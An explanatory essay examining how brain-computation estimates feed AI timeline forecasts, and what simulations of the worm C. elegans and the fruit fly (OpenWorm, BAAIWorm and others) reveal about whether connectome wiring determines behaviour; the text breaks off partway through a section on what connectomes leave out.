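# What attempts to simulate worm and fly nervous systems reveal about compute-based forecasts of AI

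## How forecasts turn brains into amounts of computation

Some forecasters of human-level artificial intelligence start by estimating how much computation a human brain does. They then work out when computers that powerful will be cheap, and treat that date as evidence about when machines will match people. Nobody can check the brain estimate directly, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain or built a faithful model of one. Biologists have, however, completely mapped the much smaller nervous systems of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Several groups have tried to turn these maps into computer models, and their results are the closest thing to a test of the forecasts.

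White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Schons estimates in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Hardware was therefore already sufficient for a simple model of the worm when the wiring was published, and any laptop now has more than enough power. Yet no simulation behaves like the worm across the range of situations it normally meets. The models reproduce single behaviours. For example, one model cited in the review *The embodied brain* (2026) uses sensory feedback to steer a simulated worm towards an attractant. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, could demonstrate basic crawling,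 but that matching the rest of the worm's repertoire "remains a future goal".

If counting neurons and synapses told us what it takes to reproduce a nervous system, this animal should have been easy.

### What a model neuron computes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them and passes a signal on. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-none electrical pulses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a spiking neuron in simple terms, as a cell that adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts where it triggers a chemical signal to the next neuron. That signal pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing, and the synaptic weight is the size and direction of the push.

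A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Modellers usually write it as a matrix *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Most entries are zero. The worm dataset used in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* covers 279 neurons, and only 2,194 of the roughly 78,000 entries in its matrix are nonzero.

Mineault points out that the matrix gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not the strength of each contact, its delay or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. A modeller has to guess these missing values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that the anatomy they had mapped was unlikely to match the functional connections exactly. Some signalling molecules act at a distance from the cell that releases them, and an electron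 microscope shows no contact where that happens.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP (floating point operation), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In the simplest kind of model neuron, processing an arriving signal takes about one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving cell.

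### The recipe

Put these pieces together and a brain becomes a number:

C = S × r × f

Here C is the number of operations per second, S the number of synapses, r the average number of signals each synapse carries per second, and f the FLOP the computer spends on each signal. Anatomists can count S, at least in a small animal, but finding r requires recording from living neurons. The value of f depends on how much of the biology the modeller thinks the computer must reproduce, which anatomy can't determine.

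The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a well-known version of this calculation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He took 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, so S is 10¹⁴, and allowed 200 calculations per second for each connection, which combines r and f. The product is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives about 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and about 10¹⁹ for one that includes the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. The larger figure uses the same 10¹⁴ connections, with 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal. Setting f to 1 reduces it to 10¹⁶, so the choice of how much detail to simulate can account for the whole thousandfold gap.

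The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on robot vision programs rather than synapse counts. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because these programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

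As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain figure, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is loose because the match itself is the only basis for that fraction.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) calls scaling up from a part such as the retina the "functional method" and modelling the brain's own mechanisms, as the synapse recipe does, the "mechanistic method". Carlsmith's preferred range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, includes both Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's lower ones.

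### From a number to a date

The next step is to compare C with a trend in hardware. Suppose that a fixed sum of money buys H operations per second in year t₀, and that this amount doubles every d years. The money will buy a brain's worth of computation in year

t = t₀ + d × log₂(C / H)

For example, a personal computer could run at over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998). The target of 100 million MIPS was a million times higher, or about 20 doublings. Moravec estimated that computer power doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, 20 doublings would take 20 to 30 years and end between 2017 and 2027. The 1998 paper gives the date as "the 2020s".

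Both forecasters revised their figures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls an estimate of 10¹² operations per second from the early 1970s, based on comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. The estimate rose to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, when he scaled by volume instead. Kurzweil's figures changed less, and he was still using 2 × 10¹⁶ in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

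| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | cheap machines | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | by 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | around 2020 or 2023 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | around 2023 |
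| Scientific American, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | around 2020 |

The roughness of these numbers is tolerable because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of C. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in C moves the date by a little over three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by ten. If computing power doubles every two years, the shifts are about seven and twenty years. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that estimates that differ by orders of magnitude shift the prediction by relatively few years.

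The hardware half of the forecast did rather well, too. Carlsmith's 2020 report lists a graphics processor that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. In the mid-1980s Moravec had expected a tenth of that speed for the same money by 2020 or 2030. (An instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same unit, but the comparison is close enough for a forecast of this kind.)

### Running a system and creating one

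The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in C, but it doesn't help if matching C leaves most of the work undone. A computer as fast as the brain still needs a suitable program to do anything brain-like. Kurzweil and Moravec both knew this. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in 2008 he predicted that people would largely have mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, nine years after his date for the $1,000 machine. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected machines that run 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, well after such machines had become cheap.

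Moravec nevertheless argued from history that hardware limited the pace of AI progress. From 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS, which Moravec called "insect brainpower", because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. Computing power then climbed past 100 MIPS within a few years, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. This is some evidence that hardware had held AI back, but it cannot show that hardware was the only constraint, since researchers also had thirty more years of ideas to draw on.

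Carlsmith makes the software objection more exact for systems that learn by distinguishing running a system from training it. Running means using the finished system, and training means adjusting its internal weights over many examples until it does the task. An image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A laboratory with enough computing power to run a system may therefore have far too little to create it. The units are also easy to confuse, because the compute for running is a rate, in FLOP/s, while the compute for training is a total, in FLOP. Later forecasts, above all Ajeya Cotra's, use the brain's rate as one input to an estimate of total training compute.

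Someone who simulates an animal hopes to avoid much of the computation needed to fit weights by reading them from a connectome, since evolution and the animal's own experience have already set them. The missing synaptic strengths matter so much because the modeller still has to fit any weight that cannot be measured.

### The worm and the fly

In the 1960s, the biologist Sydney Brenner chose *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, because it was small enough to map. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he passed over the fruit fly, which had interesting behaviour and good genetics, because some 100,000 neurons seemed too many. Mapping the worm still took 15 years. The laboratory's room-sized computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so the team traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens through thousands of photographic prints. The finished map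 is a composite of several animals.

The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* contains 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Some later papers give 300 neurons, since two of them have no known synapses. The number of synapses is surprisingly unsettled for the best-mapped nervous system in biology. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a revised dataset with 6,393 chemical synapses, and *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses a newer one with 20,589. Part of the increase may come from how synapses were scored, because a 2019 remapping weighted each one by the number of tissue slices it spanned.

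The worm does a surprising amount with this equipment. It crawls forwards and backwards, moves towards chemicals that attract it, seeks its preferred temperature and backs away when touched on the head. Zanichelli and colleagues add that it searches an area systematically when food disappears, learns to associate smells with food or harm, and has states that resemble sleep.

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses for the female brain. *Male CNS Connectome*, from Janelia, the American research campus that led the work, presents the first finished map of a male's entire central nervous system. That map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and has about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is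 real* (2026). Flies walk, manoeuvre rapidly in flight, groom themselves and court with species-specific songs. They also learn and remember, and Schons credits individual flies with something like personalities.

At Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second per connection, the worm's 5,000 synapses come to a million calculations per second, about what Moravec said AI researchers had in 1960. The fly's fifty million synapses come to 10¹⁰, which a modern computer can easily handle. Moravec's conversion gives only 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ instructions per second, for a housefly with 100,000 neurons. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of a hundred for a nervous system of roughly this size.

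The worm adds a difficulty because most of its neurons apparently do not spike. They send graded signals, which rise and fall smoothly and so have no natural number of events per second. The modeller has to choose how often to update the signals, so r becomes another modelling decision.

### What would count as success

A simulation is any computer model of a nervous system that runs forward in time, however crude. An emulation is a simulation that produces the animal's outputs through the same internal causes as the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues, who adapt the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the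 memory or report that it was missing.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and co-authors, August 2026) describes using a worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body. This produced highly realistic walking, which the paper itself calls biologically meaningless.

A forecast of AI does not strictly need emulation, since a machine that did a person's work by quite different means would still count. But a good emulation could show that a given amount of computation, with the right software, is enough to do what a particular nervous system does. A failed simulation is harder to interpret, because the model neurons may have been too simple, the weights wrong, or the computer too small, and these explanations have very different consequences for a forecast.

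That leaves three questions that the worm and the fly could help answer. The first is whether counts of neurons and synapses determine behaviour. If they do, a model with the right wiring should crawl, feed and learn with little else added, and S is a fair guide to what a nervous system can do. The second is how much biological detail a model needs, which determines f and can change Kurzweil's total by up to a factor of a thousand. The third is whether computation was ever the limit. Schons thinks it wasn't, and that the problem is a lack of data for setting the models' parameters. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists incomplete biological data as one barrier to large neural simulations, alongside memory, energy and the difficulty of running in real time. The last three should be trivial for 302 simple model neurons.

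## OpenWorm and BAAIWorm: two attempts to build a whole worm

White's team pieced together the 1986 wiring diagram from three adult hermaphrodites (the usual sex, which fertilises itself), one larva and one adult male, as Zanichelli and colleagues recount, so it does not describe any single worm. Combining them was sensible to the extent that all worms have the same wiring, and they largely do. The same neurons sit in the same places and touch the same neighbours. Whether two touching neurons form a synapse is less predictable, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. The map's 600 or so gap junctions, which are electrical links between neurons, are probably an undercount, because connectomes often miss some. The map gives modellers the wiring of a typical worm, but not the strengths of its connections.

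Attempts to use the map to simulate a worm began slowly. In 1991 Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of the physics of worm locomotion. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk describes two more ambitious plans from the late 1990s, one at the University of Oregon and one in Japan. Both would have used White's map, but neither went ahead. Hiroshima University's Virtual C. elegans project went further in 2004, with a simulated worm that responded to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. Its builders knew which neurons connected but not the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model react as a real worm would. Their result shows that some set of values will produce the response, but not that the worm uses those values. The same doubt applies to much of the later work.

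OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience in San Diego, noticed the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They chose a modular design so that contributors could change one part of the model without rebuilding the rest. The project relied on volunteers, and by 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding, according to Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*.

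### Neurons, muscles and a body in fluid

*c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) describes the program of the same name, which builds OpenWorm's nervous system. The program can build the same network at several levels of detail, because nobody knew how much detail was needed to reproduce the worm's behaviour. The simplest level uses basic spiking neurons. Higher levels give each neuron ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane and so change its voltage. The most detailed level divides each neuron into connected compartments, each with its own voltage.

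OpenWorm's default is a middle level called C1, in which each neuron is a single compartment with ion channels. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document, gives the equation for the neuron's voltage V:

C × dV/dt = I_channels + I_synapses + I_gap + I_injected

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and each term on the right is a current. I_channels is the total current through four kinds of ion channel: a constant leak, a slow and a fast potassium channel, and a calcium channel. I_synapses comes from chemical synapses and I_gap from gap junctions. I_injected is any current the modeller adds from outside.

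Since most worm neurons do not spike, a synapse at this level transmits continuously. A variable s, between 0 and 1, tracks how strongly it is transmitting:

ds/dt = k × σ((V_pre − V_th)/δ) × (1 − s) − s/τ

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron's voltage V_pre passes the threshold V_th, and δ sets how gradual the rise is. A small increase in one neuron's voltage therefore has a small effect on the next neuron. The constant k controls how fast transmission builds up, and τ controls how fast it fades. The program calculates the current by multiplying s by a fixed conductance of 0.09 nanosiemens and by a term that depends on the receiving neuron's voltage.

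The equations are standard, but many of the numbers in them are placeholders. All 302 neurons share the same four channels, whose properties come from a 2008 model of the worm's muscle because recordings from its neurons were scarce. Every chemical synapse has the same strength. Gleeson and colleagues offered two models of the continuous synapse, one from an earlier simulation of worm locomotion and the other from a model of the nerve cells that control a crustacean's stomach.

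The team had hoped to model the ion channels more accurately. A patch clamp, an electrode sealed onto a cell, can measure how a channel responds to voltage, but Sarma and colleagues found such recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channels. For the rest, they set out to build models from related channels in other organisms. This was a reasonable first guess, since most of the worm's ion channels have counterparts in vertebrates. But similar channels can open at different voltages or speeds, and nobody could check the guesses without the missing recordings.

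Neurons change the voltage of the muscles along the body wall. The worm model has 96 of these muscles in four rows of 24, though one muscle receives no connections. The voltage changes the amount of calcium inside each muscle, and the program converts the calcium into a pulling force. A second program, Sibernetic, applies the forces to a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. It uses a method from fluid physics in which each particle pushes on its near neighbours, so the simulated worm can bend and press against a surrounding liquid or gel. *Web-Based Interfaces for Virtual C. elegans Neuron Model Definition, Network Configuration* notes that the body started from a three-dimensional system by Andrey Palyanov and colleagues, whereas the pioneering locomotion models were two-dimensional.

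### What makes it crawl

Gleeson and colleagues simulated forward crawling with 39 of the worm's 302 neurons. Two command neurons, the left and right AVB, stay active throughout and connect to 18 B-type motor neurons, each of which excites muscles along either the back or the belly. The other 19 neurons, called D-type, inhibit muscles. When the B-type neurons on one side contract their muscles, they also activate the D-type neurons that relax the opposite side, and the body bends. Each B-type neuron then excites its neighbour, which carries the bend towards the tail.

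The rhythm comes from outside this network. The modellers inject regular pulses of current into DB1 and VB1, the first B-type neurons in the back and belly rows. The pulses stand in for a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input, which the worm is hypothesized to have. The head muscles receive their own oscillating current directly. The network adds the alternation between back and belly and the spread of the wave along the body. The spread also relies on an assumption, because the model links neighbouring B-type neurons in place of stretch sensors, which in a real worm would signal to each part of the body how far the part in front had bent.

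The demonstration provides even less evidence about whether synapse counts determine behaviour. c302 can multiply a baseline strength by the number of contacts between two neurons, but for the crawling circuit the team gave every connection the same weight, regardless of how many contacts the connectome recorded, and overwrote some of the wiring. The result shows only that a plausible circuit diagram can produce a realistic wave when the rhythm is supplied by hand.

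Signals also ran in only one direction, from the neurons to the muscles and then to the body. To send signals back, the program would have to turn forces on the simulated skin into activity in the sensory neurons, a step Sarma and colleagues were still developing in 2018. Without it, the simulated worm could not sense touch or food, or correct its posture. In the combined simulation of that period, modellers set the initial neuron activity by hand. Sarma and colleagues called the model's level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

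Larson gave a similarly low estimate in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, notes of his conversations with Carlsmith. He said that no model yet captured even 50% of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. This figure is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, because there is no agreed list of worm behaviours to take a percentage of. He also gives a more informative example, in which a very simple neural network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards but can't switch to crawling backwards without retraining. Even if the retrained model does reverse, nobody knows whether it does so as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons.

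Larson put part of the blame on measurement, since biologists were only just becoming able to record what the worm's nervous system does. OpenWorm planned to include as much detail as seemed necessary, reproduce the worm's behaviour across many conditions, and then test which details could be removed. That would be a good way to find the value of f, the FLOP spent on each signal, for at least one animal. The project never got as far as removing details, because it never finished a model that reproduced the behaviour across those conditions.

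### What the 2026 roadmap still lacks

In February, fifteen years after the project started, OpenWorm (2026) published a roadmap that its founders had not yet approved. It describes the existing simulation as functional but in need of stabilising. The simulation has 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, and signals still pass only from the neurons to the body. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's life.

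The roadmap also claims that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency fall within 15% of those of real worms. Other parts of the document cast doubt on this. A crawling worm takes a second or more to complete a wave, so a 15-millisecond run is far too short to measure its frequency. The roadmap also lists the software for comparing simulated and real movement as broken, and several scripts needed for the comparison do not exist yet. An earlier, longer run may have supported the figure, but it deserves little weight until somebody repeats the comparison.

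Most of the missing biology is predictable from the 2018 papers. The roadmap proposes to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes and to estimate each class's ion channels from the genes it expresses. It then adds touch, stretch sensing, chemical and temperature gradients, and neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act without a synapse. Later phases add the feeding organ, the gut, the egg-laying system and eventually all 959 adult cells outside the germ line, but none of the ten phases covers learning.

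In 2018 Sarma and colleagues named the tap response, in which a worm backs away from a tap on its dish, as the behaviour that would move OpenWorm from building tools to doing science. The 2026 roadmap still lists it as a future milestone, with a target of December 2026. To meet it, a simulated worm would have to reverse within a second of the tap and travel at least one body length. This is a clear test, and much better than watching whether a model looks like a worm.

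### BAAIWorm, step by step

Zhao and colleagues, in Lei Ma's team at Peking University, published BAAIWorm in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. It is the most complete attempt to simulate the feedback loop between the worm's nervous system, body and environment. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse model and three-dimensional anatomy, which is evidence in favour of OpenWorm's modular design.

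The team started with individual neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, BAAIWorm has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and 14 types of ion channel. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system. The lower number looks right, since Zanichelli and colleagues list expanding the model to the full nervous system as a remaining task.

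The team compared the currents in its models of five representative neurons, including sensory neurons, motor neurons and interneurons, with patch-clamp recordings. It then gave each remaining neuron the properties of a group of neurons with a similar function. This is better than giving every neuron the properties of a muscle, but the team could not directly check the other 131 of its 136 neurons, and two neurons with the same function may have different channels.

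The team then connected them. The connectome supplied the pattern of synapses and gap junctions but not their strengths, so the team fitted the strengths to calcium imaging, which films neurons that glow when they are active. From these films, the team calculated a matrix of correlations, each between −1 and 1, showing how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. A program then adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons produced a similar matrix. It did not strictly require each synapse to match the neurotransmitter the real neuron releases, so a fitted connection might excite a cell that the real one inhibits.

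The mean squared error between the simulated and real correlation matrices was 0.076. This is the squared difference between the two correlations for each pair of neurons, averaged over all pairs. Its square root, about 0.28, is the typical size of the error, so a pair with a real correlation of 0.6 might come out at around 0.3 or 0.9. The error is hard to judge without knowing how strong the real correlations are. If they were typically about 0.3 in size, a model that predicted zero for every pair would score 0.09, hardly worse than BAAIWorm.

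Finally, the team gave the network a body made of 3,341 tetrahedra (small four-faced blocks) and 96 muscles. The body moves through a simulated fluid, and the program calculates thrust and drag only at the body's surface. Food concentration varies from place to place, and the concentration at the worm's position changes the activity of its sensory neurons. Their signals pass through the network to the muscles, which move the worm to a place with a different concentration, and the cycle repeats. The simulated worm zigzags towards food this way, as real worms do.

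| | OpenWorm, February 2026 | BAAIWorm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302, all identical | 136, with their own shapes |
| Detail | one compartment, 4 ion channels | many compartments, 14 types of ion channel |
| Chemical synapse strengths | the same for all | fitted to calcium imaging |
| Sensory feedback | none | food concentration |
| Body | about 100,000 particles | 3,341 tetrahedra |
| Behaviour | forward crawling | zigzag movement towards food |

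### What BAAIWorm's results can prove

Much of the agreement between BAAIWorm and the living worm comes from fitting. The clearest case is the correlation matrix, which the team adjusted the connections to reproduce, so the error of 0.076 measures how well the adjustment worked. A test would require other data, such as recordings from worms not used in the fit, or from the same worms in a new situation. The single-neuron results are only slightly better. Zanichelli and colleagues call the comparison with five neurons a validation, but the paper's own diagram of the method lists single-neuron recordings among the data used to constrain the model.

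Another weakness of fitting to correlations is that very different sets of connection strengths can produce nearly the same correlation matrix. If neurons A and B are active together, A may be driving B, B may be driving A, or a third neuron may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues argue more generally that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. This matters for whether BAAIWorm counts as an emulation, because an emulation needs the right internal causes as well as the right pattern of activity.

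The zigzag is a better candidate for a test, because a table of correlations between neurons doesn't specify where the worm should go. How independent the test is depends on how the team set the link between motor neurons and muscles, which also shapes the movement. The zigzag is also only one behaviour, and a simple controller that turns when the food signal falls can produce it fairly easily, so the movement alone cannot show that the simulated neurons solve the problem the way the worm does.

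The team also found that removing the neurons' branches, the chemical synapses or the gap junctions from the model disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. But a program had tuned the connections with all the parts in place, and most tuned systems get worse when someone removes a part. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a worm simulation needs all this detail, which would imply a high value of f. To find out whether branches are necessary, one would have to build a model without them, fit it from the start, and see whether it still fails. It would also be useful to compare the damaged model with real worms that had lost the same connections, because the model's errors could then be informative.

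So BAAIWorm partly answers the question of whether wiring determines behaviour. It produced one natural behaviour by combining the wiring with realistic neurons, fitted connection strengths, a body and an environment. The wiring contributed, but nobody knows how much of the result came from the fitting.

### "No progress" after ten years

People interested in uploading human minds had been following research on the worm because it seemed the obvious first step. In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed the field on the online forum LessWrong. He reasoned that 25 years with a wiring diagram and adequate computers should have been enough to upload a worm. He found three abandoned projects that had filled gaps with guesswork, and concluded that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away.

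Larson replied that OpenWorm was under way. David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, replied that he was working on the problem too, and that OpenWorm had the wrong data. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, would instead use light to switch individual neurons on and off in living worms, thousands of times, while recording how the other neurons responded. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020.

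He left the project in 2012. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the same forum subtitled "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years", used these predictions to argue that the field had stalled. The post quotes Larson telling CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30% of the way to where it needed to be. It also draws on a 2014 follow-up in which Kaufman named two obstacles: nobody could read the connection weights and thresholds from a living worm, and nobody knew how they change when it learns. Existing simulations had fixed weights, so they could not learn.

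Replies added to the post as they came in changed its argument a good deal. Dalrymple explained that the field had attracted few researchers and little money, and has said elsewhere that with $1 million of seed funding he would not have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. Others pointed to recent work on worm simulation. If Dalrymple is right, the missed predictions are evidence about funding and academic careers more than about how hard it is to simulate a worm, since we can learn little about that from a project that one person leaves after a year or so.

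But lack of money is a convenient explanation for any failed project, and here it is incomplete. The Asterisk essay argues that in 2013 the tools for seeing what happens inside neurons either did not exist or were not ready. Patch clamping could manage about three neurons at a time. Better fluorescent proteins and faster microscopes arrived over the next few years, and a bigger budget in 2011 might have bought some of them sooner, or might have bought a lot of blurry films. (The essay's author is building a worm simulation with the newer tools, and so has a stake in the view that the time is now right.)

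Read literally, the title was too harsh even in 2021, since Gleeson and colleagues had published their crawling circuit three years earlier. It looks harsher now that BAAIWorm has sensory feedback, which OpenWorm lacked. BAAIWorm also depends on brain-wide calcium imaging of a kind that barely existed when Dalrymple made his predictions, which fits the view that data was the main shortage. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, presents modWorm, which addresses the first half of Larson's complaint about reversing. The model combines the complete connectome with muscles, a body and feedback from the body's posture, and it moves forwards or backwards depending on which neurons the modeller stimulates or what force acts on the body. The second half of Larson's complaint still stands, because the modeller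 chooses the stimulus and nobody has shown that the model reverses as often as a worm does, or for the same reasons.

The pessimists have so far been right about the prediction Dalrymple actually made, since no complete functional simulation existed in 2020. In 2025 the Asterisk essay still called the worm an open problem and judged that OpenWorm had made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in ten years, for lack of data. Kaufman's "hundreds of years" is much less well supported, because he extrapolated from a few small projects whose teams had moved on, at a time when nobody could read the connection weights from a living worm.

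The newest worm projects mostly work on that shortage or on the software around it. *CeDNe* (Moza and Zhang, 2025) is a tool for building models, not a simulation of a whole worm. It combines the connectome with data on gene activity, neuropeptide receptors and brain-wide recordings, and it can simulate networks and fit them to data. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, from October 2026, ports a worm simulation to Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for networks of spiking neurons. New hardware may run such a model more efficiently, but it cannot supply missing synaptic strengths.

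A study by Simeon and colleagues (2024), which Zanichelli and colleagues review, gives some idea of how much data might be enough. It left out the biophysics and trained ordinary artificial neural networks to predict worm calcium recordings. With data from 284 worms, the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and the networks had no body and received no sensory input. But a well-funded laboratory could consider recording from that many worms. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed something close to Dalrymple's old plan, with thousands of hours of experiments to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs.

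Kaufman also suggested a test that would settle whether anyone had uploaded a worm. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a signal in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, scan both, and check whether the simulations differed as the animals did. A generic simulation with fixed weights would fail however well it crawled, because it can't represent what each group learned. To pass, a modeller would need to read the effects of learning from an individual animal's synapses. The best way to learn how to do that is to record a worm's activity and then map the same worm's wiring, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe such data sets as exceptionally rare in any species.

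## Whether the worm's wiring predicts its activity

BAAIWorm's team fitted the model's connection strengths to recordings, so it is hard to tell how much the wiring contributed. A more direct test is to switch on one neuron in a living worm, see which others respond, and compare the result with a prediction from the wiring diagram. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) did this for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head and found that the wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly. Later work from the same Princeton laboratory found that the wiring is still very useful to a model that can also learn from recordings.

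### One diagram, four kinds of activity

Two neurons are enough to show why a wiring diagram might predict activity badly. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, and B has one onto A. Let A and B also stand for each neuron's activity above or below its resting level, and measure time in units of roughly how long a lone neuron takes to settle. A simple model of the pair is

dA/dt = −A + a × B

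dB/dt = −B + b × A

The terms −A and −B pull each neuron back to rest. The number a is the strength of B's effect on A, and b is the strength of A's effect on B. Each is positive if the synapse excites and negative if it inhibits. After a brief push to A, the activity changes at rates of −1 + √(ab) and −1 − √(ab). If ab is greater than 1, one of these rates is positive and the activity grows. If ab is negative, the square root is imaginary, and the activity swings above and below rest as it dies away.

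| a | b | What happens after a brief push to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both neurons become active, then fade about half as fast as a lone neuron |
| 2 | 2 | Both become more active until they reach their maximum, and stay there |
| −2 | −2 | A rises and B falls until they reach their limits, and they stay there |
| −2 | 2 | B rises and pushes A below rest, then both settle |

(The equations alone would let the activity in the middle two rows grow for ever, but real neurons have limits.)

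All four pairs have the same wiring diagram, but a pair with connection strengths of 2 could store a record of the push, while a pair with strengths of 0.5 would soon lose it. Counting the contacts helps a little, since ten contacts probably have more effect than one, but the count doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, and nobody knows the strength of a single contact. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that a wiring diagram does not give "the dynamics of even two neurons" without the strengths and timing of the connections and the properties of the cells.

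### What a connectome leaves out

Whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the chemical that the sending neuron releases and on the receiving neuron's receptors. Modellers often infer the effect from gene activity, but many neurons can both excite and inhibit the same partner. For example, the worm's AFD neuron has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

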